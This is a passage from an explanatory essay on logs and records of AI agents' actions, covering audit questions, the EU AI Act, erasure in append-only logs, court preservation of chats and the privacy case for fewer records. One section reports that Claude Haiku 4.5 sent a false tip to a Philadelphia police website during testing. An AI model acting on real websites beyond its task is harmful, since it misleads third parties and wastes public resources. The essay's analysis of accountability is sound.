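| Did protected data leave a controlled environment? | Did the email to the gym mention her health? | The kind of data in the email |
| Could a person have intervened? | Could she have stopped the email? | Whether she had a working way to stop it, and enough time |
| Did an information barrier hold? | Did anything from her bank statements end up in the email? | A link between what the agent read and what it wrote |
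| Was delegated authority valid when used? | Did the agent still have her permission when it sent the email? | When her permission began and ended, and what it covered |

The third question best shows the difficulty. The agent was allowed to search the mailbox and write to the gym. If it told the gym that she could no longer afford the fee, she might want to know whether it had taken that from a bank statement. The entries "Search the mailbox" and "Send the email" would be accurate whether or not it had, and a hash chain would protect them without showing where the claim came from.

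Janssen assumes a log that lists only actions, their times and whether the system permitted them. More detailed logs would fill some of these gaps. For example, someone with the full text of the email could see whether it mentioned her health. Janssen has planned an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to settle the same questions using different kinds of record, but has published no results. He also stresses that a log that meets his criterion can still be false or incomplete.

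The AI Act doesn't require this extra structure. Zhao notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors also miss failures in how people and AI systems share work, such as confusion over who was supposed to check a result. A company could therefore keep every log the Act demands and still be unable to tell a customer whether the system followed her instructions.

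### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Sometimes the person who needs a record of what an AI did never used it. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

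A website that receives a form normally has the text, the time and the sender's network address, none of which reliably shows that an AI wrote the message. With the identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, the tip could have arrived with a signed label that named Anthropic, gave a session number and a contact address, and stated that the message came from an automated test. The police could then have discarded the tip or called the company the same day.

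*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends a separate view for outsiders, which would contain much of this. But the paper found few published ways to undo or challenge an agent's action. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of its 63 sources, ways to undo an action in two, and a way to challenge an action in one. Companies may have such procedures without publishing them.

A receipt from the police website could also have helped. Under Figuera's system, it would have gone to the owner of the agent's authorization token, presumably Anthropic, whose software could have detected that a test had contacted a real police department. But someone has to check for such receipts, and a police website has even less reason than a business to install software that issues them.

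An operator who wanted to mislead a police tip line would leave out the AI label, so an unlabeled tip could still come from an AI. The police could not solve this by requiring everyone to identify themselves, because many witnesses give information only if they can remain anonymous.

### Chats kept for a court

In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. The order covered most consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement.

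A person who deleted a chat that summer saw it disappear from her history, but OpenAI still had a copy. At least one user asked to intervene in the case to object, and the judge refused. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement. The company still had to keep what it had already set aside, and the duty continued for some accounts that the publishers had identified.

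In November 2025, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The judges had reasons to consider the chats relevant, and they imposed confidentiality rules. But users had written the chats for other purposes, and a detailed personal conversation can still reveal who wrote it after names are removed.

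### Chats after death

A user's death leaves open who can exercise her rights. The GDPR does not protect the data of dead people, although EU countries can make their own rules. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2018 that the parents of a girl who died at 15 had inherited access to her Facebook account, including her messages. Many US states have a law that lets an executor read the contents of a dead person's communications only if that person had consented. Legislators wrote it with email and social media in mind, and it is unclear whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as a communication under it.

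In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI. Her son had killed her and then himself that August, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. It also complains that OpenAI declined to provide his full chat history. The estate represents the victim, not the user, so it can't simply claim his account.

When a dead user's estate sues a chatbot company, there are good reasons both to disclose the user's chats and to withhold them. People tell chatbots things they hide from their families, and they may want those things kept private even after they die. But the company holds the chats, so it can choose which parts the estate sees until a court orders it to release more. A signed copy held by someone else would show whether the company had changed the chats, but the estate would still need permission to read them.

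### Chats for sale

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says user data will move to the buyer, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

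The sale has a practical justification, since users can continue their old conversations only if the new owner has them. The objection is that they confided in one company and will now depend on another. A signed, complete log would worsen the problem, because a buyer could be more certain that each conversation was genuine and that nothing was missing.

### Erasing an entry from an append-only log

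The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. This right seems incompatible with a log in which any deletion can be detected. The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the permanent part of the log.

The simplest method is to store the text elsewhere and put only its hash in the log. Deleting the text then leaves only the hash. As with signed chat messages, the software first adds a long random value, called a *salt*, so that nobody can identify a short entry by hashing likely guesses:

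stored value = H(salt ‖ entry)

A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so guessing is infeasible once both the text and the salt are gone.

Another method keeps the text in the log in encrypted form:

1. The software encrypts each entry with a separate random key.
2. It adds the encrypted entry to the log.
3. When the user asks for an entry to be erased, whoever holds its key destroys every copy of the key.
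4. The unreadable entry stays in place, so proofs for the rest of the log still work.

The owner of Figuera's public receipts could do this herself by destroying her secret key. The label, the time and the name of the service that signed each receipt would remain visible and might reveal that she uses a particular clinic or bank.

Data protection authorities have discussed these methods mainly for blockchains, which are also append-only. France's authority, the CNIL, wrote in 2018 that destroying the key or the secret value behind a hash could have nearly the same effect as erasing the data, though it did not call the two equivalent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was stricter in its draft guidelines of April 2025. It advised against putting personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles, and noted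 that encrypted and hashed data can still be personal data. It also said that technical impossibility does not excuse a failure to erase data.

On that view, a provider should plan for erasure before it writes the first entry. If the provider says it has destroyed every copy of a user's key, she also can't easily check that claim, because a hidden backup would leave no sign in the log. She wouldn't need the assurance if only she had ever had the key, but the provider may still have the original text from running the agent.

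### The case for fewer records

The best protection for a private conversation may be to keep no record of it. A court can't order a company to hand over a chat it never stored, a bankrupt company can't sell it, and a thief can't steal it. Users controlled neither the OpenAI order nor the Character.AI sale, and a privacy policy written years earlier could not have ruled out either. Even a careful and honest provider can only promise what it will do while it owns the data and the law lets it choose.

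This argument is stronger for agents because their logs contain other people's information. When the woman's agent searched her mailbox, it may have read a friend's account of an illness. The friend never chose the agent, doesn't know that the log exists and can't delete the entry.

Supporting claims about what an agent did not do requires the greatest loss of privacy. An agent-side log can support "I did not open your bank account" only if it lists everywhere the agent went, including visits unrelated to the bank. A person would have to accept close surveillance of her affairs to be reassured about one of them. Few people read such histories, so most of the collected data would never reassure anyone.

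Verifiability can also harm the user. She can plausibly deny that an ordinary leaked transcript is genuine, but a signature would remove that doubt for an abusive partner, an employer or a hostile government as well as for a judge. Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer designed Off-the-Record Messaging in 2004 to avoid this problem. It lets both people in a conversation confirm who wrote each message, but neither can prove it to an outsider afterwards. If providers signed transcripts, users would lose that protection.

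Keeping more records also does not always make people more honest. *Record Sufficiency* cites a survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who noticed a change in their organization considered it an improvement, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

The argument is persuasive against a permanent, central archive of everything agents do, but weaker against a record that the user holds herself, that covers only consequential actions and that she can delete after a few weeks. In the gym case, she could keep the sent email, withhold her bank password and check the login history her bank already keeps, all without creating a new log.

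The privacy argument against keeping records is weakest where the provider's own conduct is in question. Someone who suspects that an employee read her chats needs a log of staff access, and only the provider can create one. A provider that keeps no such log on privacy grounds protects its own staff most. The log needs only the time of access, the reason and a code for the employee, so it doesn't have to include any of the conversation.
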